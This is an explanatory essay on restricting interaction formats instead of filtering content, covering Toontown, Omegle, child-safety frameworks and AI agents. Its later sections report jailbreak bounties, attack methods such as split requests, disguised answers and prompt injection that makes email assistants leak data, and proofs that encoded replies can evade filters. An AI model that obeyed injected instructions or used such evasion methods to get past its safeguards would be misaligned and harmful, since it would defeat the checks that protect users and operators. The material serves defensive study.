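# Restricting the format of interaction instead of filtering content

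## What it means to restrict the format of an interaction

Operators of online services, from children's games to AI assistants, have two broad ways to stop people doing harm through them. They can judge each message or action and block the bad ones, or they can remove the feature that the harm depends on, such as free chat between strangers, web access for an AI system, or a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. Computer scientists were writing about versions of this choice in the 1970s. It matters again because of AI agents, language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner.

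A customer might ask a furniture shop's chatbot, "Can I return a sofa after sixty days?" In one design, a language model writes a reply in its own words, and a second program, the filter, checks it before the customer sees it. If the reply looks abusive or promises something the shop does not offer, the customer gets an apology instead. In the other design, the model can only pick one of twenty answers that the shop's staff wrote and approved beforehand. It cannot insult anyone or invent a discount, whatever the customer types. But it may pick the wrong answer, which can cost somebody money if the question is about returns, and a customer whose question the staff did not foresee gets an answer that doesn't fit.

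A system's interaction format is the kinds of input, output, action and memory it allows, and how long an interaction can last, regardless of what anyone says. A format restriction removes or narrows part of that format for everyone it applies to, without evaluating individual messages. A content filter, by contrast, is a rule or model that evaluates individual inputs or outputs and blocks or changes those it classifies as harmful.

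In the notation of *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a safeguard returns a text x unchanged if x is in P, the set of permitted texts, and otherwise returns a harmless replacement x′. Both shop designs fit this formula, but they define P differently. For the filter, P contains every text with an acceptable meaning, so checking a text requires judging its meaning. For the restriction, P is a list of twenty strings, so checking membership is trivial. Glukhov and colleagues describe the restriction as limiting what a text can be, whereas a filter limits what it can contain, and they accept that the restriction excludes many safe texts. A list of banned words can be applied without understanding meaning, but it counts as a filter because it is still used to judge every message, and a misspelling can defeat it.

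The shop's staff can check twenty answers once, at leisure, whereas a filter has to be right every time, including on messages written to fool it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) studies one such threat. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI system reads, to make the system follow an outsider's instructions. According to the paper, filters make attacks harder because an attacker must deceive the detector as well as the main model, but they remain heuristic and cannot guarantee that every attack will be stopped. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nonetheless identifies filters as the most widely deployed defence for AI agents.

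### What an operator can restrict

An operator can limit what users enter, for example by replacing the text box with a menu. *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007) describes how children in Disney's online game Toontown talked by choosing preset sentences. The operator can also limit what the system returns, either to a fixed list of answers or, less drastically, to text without links or images, since a link can carry private data to whoever runs the site it points to.

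For AI agents, the most important part of the format is usually what the system may do. Removing a tool restricts the format, and so does ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents as trading some functionality for stricter protection.

An operator can also restrict a system's memory, though this is easier to overlook. The operator can stop the system from keeping anything between sessions, or make it forget within one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words, and only then lets the model write a reply from the results. The instruction is therefore no longer in the model's context when it writes the reply.

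Lastly, an operator can limit how long or how often anyone uses the service, for example with a daily time limit or an hourly message cap.

### What falls outside the term

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not change the format of the interaction. Users can still type anything and the model can still write anything, but harmful replies become less likely. Developers normally use such training alongside other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine protections in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Content filters and most format restrictions belong to the deployment stage.

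Restricting the format of an interaction is also different from deciding who may use a service or closing it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for how AI developers can respond to incidents after release, lists five options: restrictions on particular users, limits on frequency of access, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on use cases, and full shutdown. Frequency limits are format restrictions, and so are capability restrictions that switch off a feature. Blocking a user is an access decision, and a full shutdown leaves no service whose usefulness could be assessed. In practice, operators combine these measures. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI personas, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. This was a format restriction, with an age check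 to determine which users it applied to.

Use-case restrictions are harder to classify as either format restrictions or content filters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a shop that wants its chatbot to talk only about furniture. The shop could use a topic classifier, a separate model that labels each message as about furniture or not, and reject the messages that aren't. This resembles a format restriction in that every customer gets the same narrower service, but the classifier still filters messages by their content, and it can make mistakes. Because it gives the whole message a single label, a message that is only partly about furniture may get through with other content in it.

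A stricter option in the same case study is an allowlist, a list of permitted requests with everything else refused. The developers write down the requests an honest customer might make, and the system checks whether each incoming message is similar enough to one of them. Judging similarity is also fuzzy, and a cleverly worded message could match the wrong entry. But a matching mistake makes the system carry out the wrong item from a list on which, presumably, every item is safe, whereas a mistake by the topic classifier lets an arbitrary message reach a model that can answer anything. The topic classifier is therefore a broad content filter, while the allowlist is a format restriction that includes a judgement, much like the chatbot with twenty answers, whose model also has to work out what the customer wants.

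### Origins in computer security

The principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on how to keep the users of a shared computer out of one another's data. It limits the damage from an error or accident without anyone having to predict which program will go wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder pair it with the reasoning behind allowlists, that access should rest on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to catch. People soon notice when the system refuses a legitimate item that someone forgot to permit, but perhaps nobody notices when it lets through a dangerous item that someone forgot to prohibit. Today's AI agents mostly don't follow these principles. *Systems Security Foundations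 for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all of its tools whether or not the task needs them. One difficulty is that a language model can perform so many functions that its needs are hard to fix in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which recipient or file or amount it may name, how much data comes back, and how much authority it may hand to a sub-agent.

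*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to its owner. Lampson approached the problem by listing the channels through which data might escape. A channel is any means by which information or effects pass from one party to another, intended or not. The program might remember the data until its owner next calls it, or write it to a file. It might also encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to see, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can observe. Lampson's remedies are format restrictions. A confined program must have no memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, with no calls to any other program, would be enough to confine it, but Lampson dismisses that as "quite impractical". Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a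 few bits or tens of bits without anyone having to read it for hidden messages, though getting to zero takes much more. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that files and bills can be closed off with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channels, such as machine load, reduces performance unreasonably.

### Capacity

Lampson's "few bits" measures capacity, the most information a channel can carry. One choice among N options carries at most log2(N) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice from a menu of sixteen sentences therefore carries at most 4 bits, and a choice from the shop's twenty answers at most about 4.3. A free-text message of 200 characters, using only letters and spaces, could carry up to about 950 bits.

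The formula also shows that two people who have agreed on a code can still pass information through a menu. A ten-digit phone number holds about 33 bits, and each choice from a twenty-item menu carries about 4.3 bits, so eight choices are enough to send one. The menu makes the exchange slower and dependent on a prior agreement, but it leaves a residual channel, meaning one that stays open after a format restriction. Limiting how often people may choose reduces the total information that gets through.

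Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model with only two permitted replies. Each reply still gives out one bit, and over enough separate requests those bits can add up to a text that the operator meant to withhold. Only a model with a single fixed reply gives out no information, because log2(1) is zero. The two-reply result is a worst case that assumes the user can freely instruct the model on how to choose its replies. An operator can remove much of this risk by also restricting the input, but that makes the model even less useful.

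Capacity limits how much information an interaction can carry, which has no direct relation to how much harm the information can do. A burglar can learn that a house is empty from a single "yes", while an encyclopedia contains many millions of bits and harms almost nobody.

### Capability loss and bypass cost

Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how much legitimate usefulness it removes (capability loss) and how much time, skill, money or access someone needs to cause the harm despite it (bypass difficulty). Both measures apply to filters as well as to format restrictions. A filter causes capability loss when it blocks a harmless message, and its bypass difficulty is the effort of finding a wording that gets a harmful message through.

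An earlier version of bypass cost is Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor", which compares the effort of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would exhaust them in less than half a second. They also warn that the work factor can rarely be calculated this neatly, because attackers tend to wait for a fault or look for a mistake in the implementation instead of trying every key, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. The same is true of most restrictions that operators put on games and AI products, so estimating bypass cost usually means judging which other routes exist and who is likely to find them.

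A restriction can make a system secure but much less useful, or keep it useful without making it fully secure. Two case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate these outcomes. In the first, an assistant finds and sorts files on a computer from a loose description, such as "all tax-related PDF files". If the developers let the model choose only from a fixed set of commands, the design is immune to prompt injection because the model never looks at the files. But it also loses most of the benefit of a language model, which was to recognise a tax document from a vague request. In the second, an assistant answers questions about a company's database by writing and running code. Confining that code to a sandbox, an enclosed environment with only the connections it needs, does not reduce usefulness by their assessment, but private data can still leave through the charts and analyses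 the assistant is meant to produce.

The capability that honest users lose to a restriction and the effort needed to bypass it can vary independently. The loss depends on what honest users were doing with the part that the operator removed, while the effort depends on what remains available, both inside the service and outside it. If a free rival offers the same feature, a determined user may need only a minute to get around even a restriction with no gaps, by opening an account there.

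## Finding which part of the interaction the harm depends on

Before comparing a filter with a restriction, an operator has to know how the harm happens. The operator can work this out by writing down the chain of events from the service's first action to the eventual injury or loss, then marking the events the harm requires, because a safeguard on any other event can be bypassed.

One example is Omegle, a chat site that paired random strangers for one-to-one conversations. In 2014 it paired an eleven-year-old girl with a man in his late thirties, who spent the next three years forcing her to send him sexual images and recruit other children. She later sued, and in 2022 a federal court in Oregon let the case go ahead, reasoning that the site had connected the two "before any content is exchanged between them". In *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal*, Goldman objects that a pairing harms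 nobody if the two people can never communicate, so the harm must come from what they sent each other. Both points matter to a designer, because the harm required both the pairing and the conversation, and removing either would have prevented it.

Removing conversation would have left Omegle with no service, whereas keeping children apart from adults would have meant checking ages, which Goldman argues would have been expensive, imperfect and risky for users' privacy. Omegle eventually closed. The legal publication Lawfare reported that, according to the plaintiff's lawyer, the closure was a condition of the settlement.

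### Four kinds of harm

The harm often depends on information, an action or contact between people. Information is the necessary part when a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon. An action may be a payment, a deletion or the sending of private data, and the words around it can be ordinary. On Omegle, the harm depended on contact between people. New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta also concerned contact. The state alleged that Instagram's algorithms recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*.

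Finally, the harm may build up over months of messages that do no damage individually. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) consulted child-development experts and AI companies about what makes chatbots risky for teenagers. The experts worried about designs that simulate intimacy, agree with everything and encourage long use, because these can take away the disagreement and awkwardness through which adolescents learn to deal with other people. Neugnot-Cerioli therefore recommends looking at patterns of interaction instead of categories of content. This is mostly expert judgement, since research on the long-term effects lags behind the products.

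A jury in Los Angeles has accepted a similar argument about social media. On 25 March 2026 it found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to both when she was young (Scientific American, *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl later refused a new trial, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content" (The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Both companies plan to appeal, and a verdict about one person is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

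### The 4Cs and where AI fits them poorly

People who work on child safety already have a classification of this sort. Livingstone and Stoilova (2021), in *The 4Cs*, divide online risks to children into four categories:

- **Content:** the child sees or engages with harmful material.
- **Contact:** an adult starts a harmful interaction with the child.
- **Conduct:** the child takes part in, witnesses or suffers harmful behaviour, typically among peers.
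- **Contract:** the child is party to, or exploited by, a harmful commercial arrangement, such as gambling or a service that leaves personal data exposed.

An earlier version from 2009 had only the first three. The researchers added the contract category after commercial risks had come to be overlooked. They treat privacy, health and fair treatment as risks that can arise in all four categories.

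Content corresponds to harm from information, while contact and conduct both involve contact between people. Contract covers some harmful actions, such as unwanted spending. Accumulation has no category of its own and appears mainly under health.

The 4Cs were written with people and companies in mind, so an AI companion, which is neither an adult stranger nor another child, is hard to place. Official bodies have put it in different categories. *Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026), a report for the European Commission, reproduces a table that links AI chatbots to content and health risks. The Department for Education's guidance for English schools, *KCSIE 2026*, includes under contact any generative AI that simulates harmful interaction with other users. *The 4 Cs of online safety* (Govender, 2026), written for the children's charity NSPCC, also discusses chatbots and companions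 under contact. The choice matters because treating a companion as a content risk may lead an operator to filter what it writes, whereas treating it as a contact risk may lead it to ask whether a child should be talking to the companion at all.

AI agents fit these categories even less well. If an assistant deletes a teenager's coursework by mistake, nobody has contacted the teenager, and the teenager has neither seen anything harmful nor behaved badly. The nearest category is contract, because it includes badly designed services, but classifying the harm that way doesn't help an operator see that the deletion tool needs examining.

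### Two tests

Two questions help connect a harm to a safeguard. The first, the perfect-reviewer test, is whether the harm could still occur if every message passed a perfect reviewer. This reviewer understands everything a message means, including anything hidden in it, but sees one message at a time and doesn't know who sent it or what came before. If the harm could still occur, no improvement in filtering individual messages will be enough to prevent it.

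A harm can pass this test without any message, as happened with a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed over a video. Many users believed that the company would reward clips showing more than 100 miles an hour. Several young people died in a crash while travelling faster than that with the feature open on one of their phones, and their parents sued. The young people had not shared anything, so a reviewer would have had no message to read.

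Game ratings offer some evidence of how often a review of content misses this kind of risk. Germany's rating body, the USK, now also considers functions such as chat and paid random items. Citing a USK representative, Fegert and Melchior report that at least one of the new criteria applied to around 30% of the games submitted since the change. About a third of those received a higher age rating as a result. So roughly one in ten of the submitted games got a higher rating because of such functions.

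The missing-feature test asks whether the harm could occur if one particular feature did not exist. The operator should ask this about each feature that the service could lose and still be worth running, since almost any harm disappears if the whole service does. The two answers together narrow the choice:

| Could the harm get past a perfect reviewer? | Could it occur without the feature? | What this implies |
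|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Remove or narrow the feature. A filter cannot be enough. |
| No | No | Either may work. Compare the filter's errors with the usefulness lost. |
| No | Yes | Filter. Removing the feature costs usefulness and leaves the harm possible. |
| Yes | Yes | Neither is enough alone. Look for another necessary link, or for a measure outside the conversation, such as deciding who may use the service. |

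The tests are better at ruling safeguards out than at choosing between those that remain. A real filter may miss a harm that a perfect reviewer would stop, so the filter's error rate has to be estimated separately.

American judges have been asking a related question in cases involving Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), the judge considered each alleged defect of several social media platforms separately, asking whether the company could fix it without changing which users' content it published. The judge allowed claims about image effects that alter a child's face, because the plaintiffs alleged that seeing the altered picture was harmful whether or not the child posted it. The judge did not allow claims about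 endless feeds and the lack of default limits on session length, because fixing those would mean publishing less.

That sorting is a poor guide for operators, because a default time limit is a format restriction even though the court treated it as a publishing decision. The courts also disagree. In the Los Angeles case, Kuhl held before the trial that a company could be liable for infinite scroll itself, even if the feature harmed users by keeping them looking at harmful content.

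### Four cases

An outsider sends a user an email asking for a project plan, and the user's email assistant obeys and forwards it. A perfect reviewer would catch many such emails, because they are obviously written to manipulate a machine, but it could not catch all of them. "Please send me the latest plan" is an innocent request when it comes from a colleague, and the reply is an ordinary email with an ordinary attachment. The reply is a leak only because of who receives it. A leak can therefore get past the reviewer, but it can't happen if the assistant has no way to send anything outside the organisation, which points to a restriction.

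But the operator has to define the feature broadly enough. Removing the send button does not help if the assistant can still display links or images that carry data to another site. The harm also has to depend on that feature. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that allowing emails only within the user's organisation would stop documents from leaving it, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous. An attacker might also want the assistant to delete or hide an important message, which doesn't require sending anything.

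**A companion on which a user becomes dependent.** Each message might be as harmless as "I'm glad you're back, how was your day?", so the perfect reviewer would pass all of them. The missing-feature test is harder to apply here. Without memory between sessions, the companion would probably be less attractive, but a lonely user could still return every night. With a daily time limit, the user could still come to rely on the permitted hour. Only removing open-ended chat would certainly prevent dependence on it, and that chat is most of a companion service's product. An operator can accept that loss for some users, as Character.AI did for minors. Otherwise the case belongs in the table's last row, and limits on memory or time are attempts to reduce the harm. How much to expect from them depends on the evidence on long conversations.

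When a user asks a model for dangerous technical instructions, the harm is in the text of the reply. A perfect reviewer would block a complete set of instructions in one reply, but might pass them if the user split the request into many innocent-looking questions and the reviewer saw each one separately. Taking away web access, images or memory might make the reply less accurate without preventing it, because the model may already know enough to write it. The harm depends on the model's ability to answer technical questions in free text, which a general assistant can't lose. That leaves filtering, normally together with training the model to refuse.

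**A shop's chatbot talked into an embarrassing statement.** In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack", a customer gets the chatbot to say something silly or rude about the company and publishes a picture of it. A perfect reviewer who knew what would embarrass the shop could prevent this. A fixed list of approved answers could almost entirely prevent it too. A customer might still ask whether the sofas are badly made and get the approved reply "Yes, we can help with that", but the joke would be weak. Both safeguards are possible, so the shop can choose between them on cost. The harm depends on free text, as it does with the dangerous instructions, but a furniture shop can do without free text far more easily than a general assistant can.

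### When one feature carries several harms

The main objection is that real products seldom have one harm per feature. The table in Fegert and Melchior's report, which comes from a tool for auditing online services by Manolios, Chaudron and colleagues (2026), links users' comments to content, conduct, contract, health and privacy risks. The same problem applies to AI products. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, a review of the companion service by an American non-profit, describes emotional attachment, sexual conversations with minors, encouragement of self-harm and explicit advice on dangerous activities, all through the same chat feature. Even a perfect reviewer that stopped the other three would miss much of the emotional attachment.

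The objection is correct, so an operator should apply the tests to each harm separately, never to a product as a whole. The tests may give different results for different harms, and the operator then needs to rank the harms by severity and frequency. Livingstone and Stoilova distinguish risk, the probability of harm, from harm itself. A child who comes across pornography has run a risk but may be unharmed. Frequency should therefore mean the number of people exposed multiplied by the share who are harmed.

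Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion service insults 50,000 users a year, makes 2,000 dependent on it and contributes to one death. If an insult counts as 1, a case of dependence as 100 and a death as 100,000, the totals are 200,000 for dependence, 100,000 for the death and 50,000 for insults. Anyone who thinks a death is more than 2,000 times as bad as a case of dependence would rank the death first. The weights are debatable, but the operator may only need to know that insults come last either way.

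The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) summarised a report from Australia's online safety regulator, which found that 8% of children aged 10 to 17, about 200,000, had used an AI companion, while 79% had used either a companion or a general assistant. One in five of that larger group, or nearly 400,000 children, turned to these systems daily for advice on matters such as health and feelings. That is about twice as many as had ever used a companion, so a regulator or operator concerned about emotional reliance would miss many of them by looking only at products sold as companions.

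Averages can also hide the people most at risk. In a British survey cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% of children with special educational needs or health conditions. If a harm is concentrated in such a group, it makes sense to rank that harm separately for them, and perhaps to restrict the feature only for them.

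Once the harms are ranked, the operator can work down the list and check whether the safeguards already chosen deal with each one. In the invented example, removing open-ended chat to address dependence would also remove nearly all the insults and the encouragement of self-harm, since they come from the same free text. An operator who started with the death and built a very good filter for self-harm would still have 2,000 dependent users.

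## Estimating what a content filter will catch

No real filter matches the perfect reviewer, so an operator who is still considering one needs to know what share of harmful messages it lets through and what share of harmless messages it blocks. Developers often publish some version of both figures, which are easy to misread because harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones and attackers don't behave like average users.

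### How filters judge a message

The simplest filter, a word list, takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it blocks a nurse's question about overdoses and misses a politely worded threat.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each message a score, roughly the probability that the message is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks every message that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Classifiers can check the user's messages (input classifiers) or the model's replies (output classifiers).

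*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic produces labelled examples for filters against help with weapons. The researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for each category. The researchers also have these translated, paraphrased, or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The classifier needs the permitted examples to learn not to block everything near a dangerous subject.

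An output classifier also has to work while the model is still writing, because users see the reply as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), Anthropic's classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful given its first k tokens. It stops the reply once the estimate crosses the threshold, but the user may already have read the beginning by then.

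The third method is to give a general language model the conversation and a written policy, and ask it whether the conversation violates the policy. This makes the policy easy to change, but a large model is expensive to run on every message. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, reduce the cost by having Anthropic's model, Claude, assess its own conversation immediately after replying, because it has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so a harm that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. The assessment comes after the reply, so it can help find people who misuse the service, but it can't stop the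 first harmful answer.

### Why rare harm produces many false positives

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked messages, or about 8.7%, are harmful. The filter blocks more than ten harmless messages for each harmful one, even though it catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless ones.

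In general, if b is the share of messages that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, the harmful share of what the filter blocks is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, this share depends far more on f than on c. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop another 40 harmful messages but raise the harmful share only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would reduce the number of wrongly blocked messages to about 500 and raise the harmful share to about 66%. But if only 10 messages in the million were harmful, which may be more realistic for serious requests about weapons, even the improved filter would block about 500 harmless messages to stop nine or ten harmful ones.

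How much the false positives matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the user sees a refusal, the filter wrongly interrupts 9,990 people or tasks. If staff spend two minutes on each flagged message, reviewing the flags from a million messages takes about 365 hours. If a flag only triggers a second, more thorough classifier, the burden may be negligible.

The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per user. At 1% per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. In practice, they cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden subject, such as toxicologists and security engineers, so most users may never notice the filter while a few find the service unusable. An operator should therefore estimate false positives separately for the groups most likely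 to get them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published evidence for filters comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests focus on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps to build a weapon, so a method that works every time is much more dangerous than one leaked answer.

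Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, describes a first test on a prototype filter. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them took an active part, each trying to get answers to the same ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720. Some extracted some harmful information, but nobody obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused so many harmless requests that it might not have been practical to deploy, so this result is little evidence of how much a filter that customers would tolerate can catch.

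The usually quoted refusal and compute figures come from a later version. Anthropic tested that version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

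People change their approach when an attack fails, which a test with a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one.

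Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weakness. Both points are fair for chemistry, but the first is much weaker for malicious software, because an attacker can run the code to see whether it works.

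Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then redesigned the system. The original judged requests and replies separately, so an attacker could scatter a request among innocent-looking material, or have the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only beside the request. The new "exchange classifier" reads each reply together with what prompted it. This took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a first screen that takes little compute. It is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and the system combines the two scores for those exchanges. Many false positives are acceptable in the first screen because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

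Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the finished system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. During a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires about 1% more computation.

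| System | Test | Successful attacks | Refusals on real traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 hours, ten questions | No universal jailbreak | Too high for practical use | High |
| 2025 later version | 10,000 machine-written prompts | 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers | Up 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% |
| 2025 public demonstration | About 3,700 hours, eight questions | One universal jailbreak, one borderline | Not reported | Not reported |
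| 2026 successor | About 1,736 hours, eight questions | One high-risk vulnerability, none universal | 0.05% of queries | About 1% |

The redesign's clearest improvement is in cost, and the evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the totals suggest. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts against the redesign would find 3.7 on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The true probability is probably higher, since many attempts come from the same person trying variations of one idea. Comparing refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% also exaggerates the improvement, because a later build of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

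Bounty programmes can also miss attacks. Participants found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the new system, which lacked the probe, but expert attackers outside the programme found some using substantial effort and automated tools.

An attack that succeeds may give the attacker a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of disguise on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

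### Filters in use during 2026

Claude Fable 5 has a filter that is set to be very cautious. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers it instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes justified blocks, so it's an upper limit on disruption and not a false-positive rate. It's also an average, and a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, shows the less capable model answering 100% of one benchmark.

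Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this caution a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Despite this margin, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. The US government responded by imposing export controls three days after the launch, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

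Biology was even harder to filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because useful and dangerous work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. So better training can reduce false positives without simply loosening the threshold, although Anthropic gave no miss rate for the new version, saying only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so the filter restricts a professional biologist about as much as removing the subject would.

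*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares several companies' safeguards under the same conditions. It estimates what an attacker would need to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in all the fields cost $58, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost over $14,000. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, and assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold.

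Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the safeguards of leading AI models had a 100% failure rate in the UK AI Security Institute's tests against adaptive attackers, who study a safeguard and change approach until it fails. How long the safeguards lasted varied widely. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, and Davies reports that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. A good filter therefore increases the effort needed to bypass it, and an operator should ask whether the likely attackers would make that effort.

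All of these estimates assume that the filter is running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in coverage in its own risk report. In their first bounty, Sharma and colleagues found a smaller fault, a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. An operator should test the whole installed system, since a classifier's score on a test set will not reveal either problem.

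### What the impossibility results prove

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can verify the meaning of a reply if the recipient can decode it and the filter can't. Suppose a model has four possible replies, A, B, C and D, of which only D is harmful. The user has told the model to swap D with one of the others, and the filter can't determine which. If the model outputs A, the reply may mean A or D, and the same is true of B and C. A filter that must never let the harmful meaning through therefore has to block everything. In the general proof, the filter must permit either no texts or all texts up to the maximum length.

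The proof assumes a model that can carry out any such recoding, a user who can reverse it, and a filter that doesn't know the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that existing models might not meet the first condition, but they expect the problem to grow as models gain tools such as code interpreters. The third condition is easier to prevent, because a filter that also reads the request may see the user setting up the code. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block such requests.

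Glukhov and colleagues base their argument about filtering requests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's text how it will behave. If a user's instructions amount to a program, the filter may be unable to predict their effect without running them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard on real machines too.

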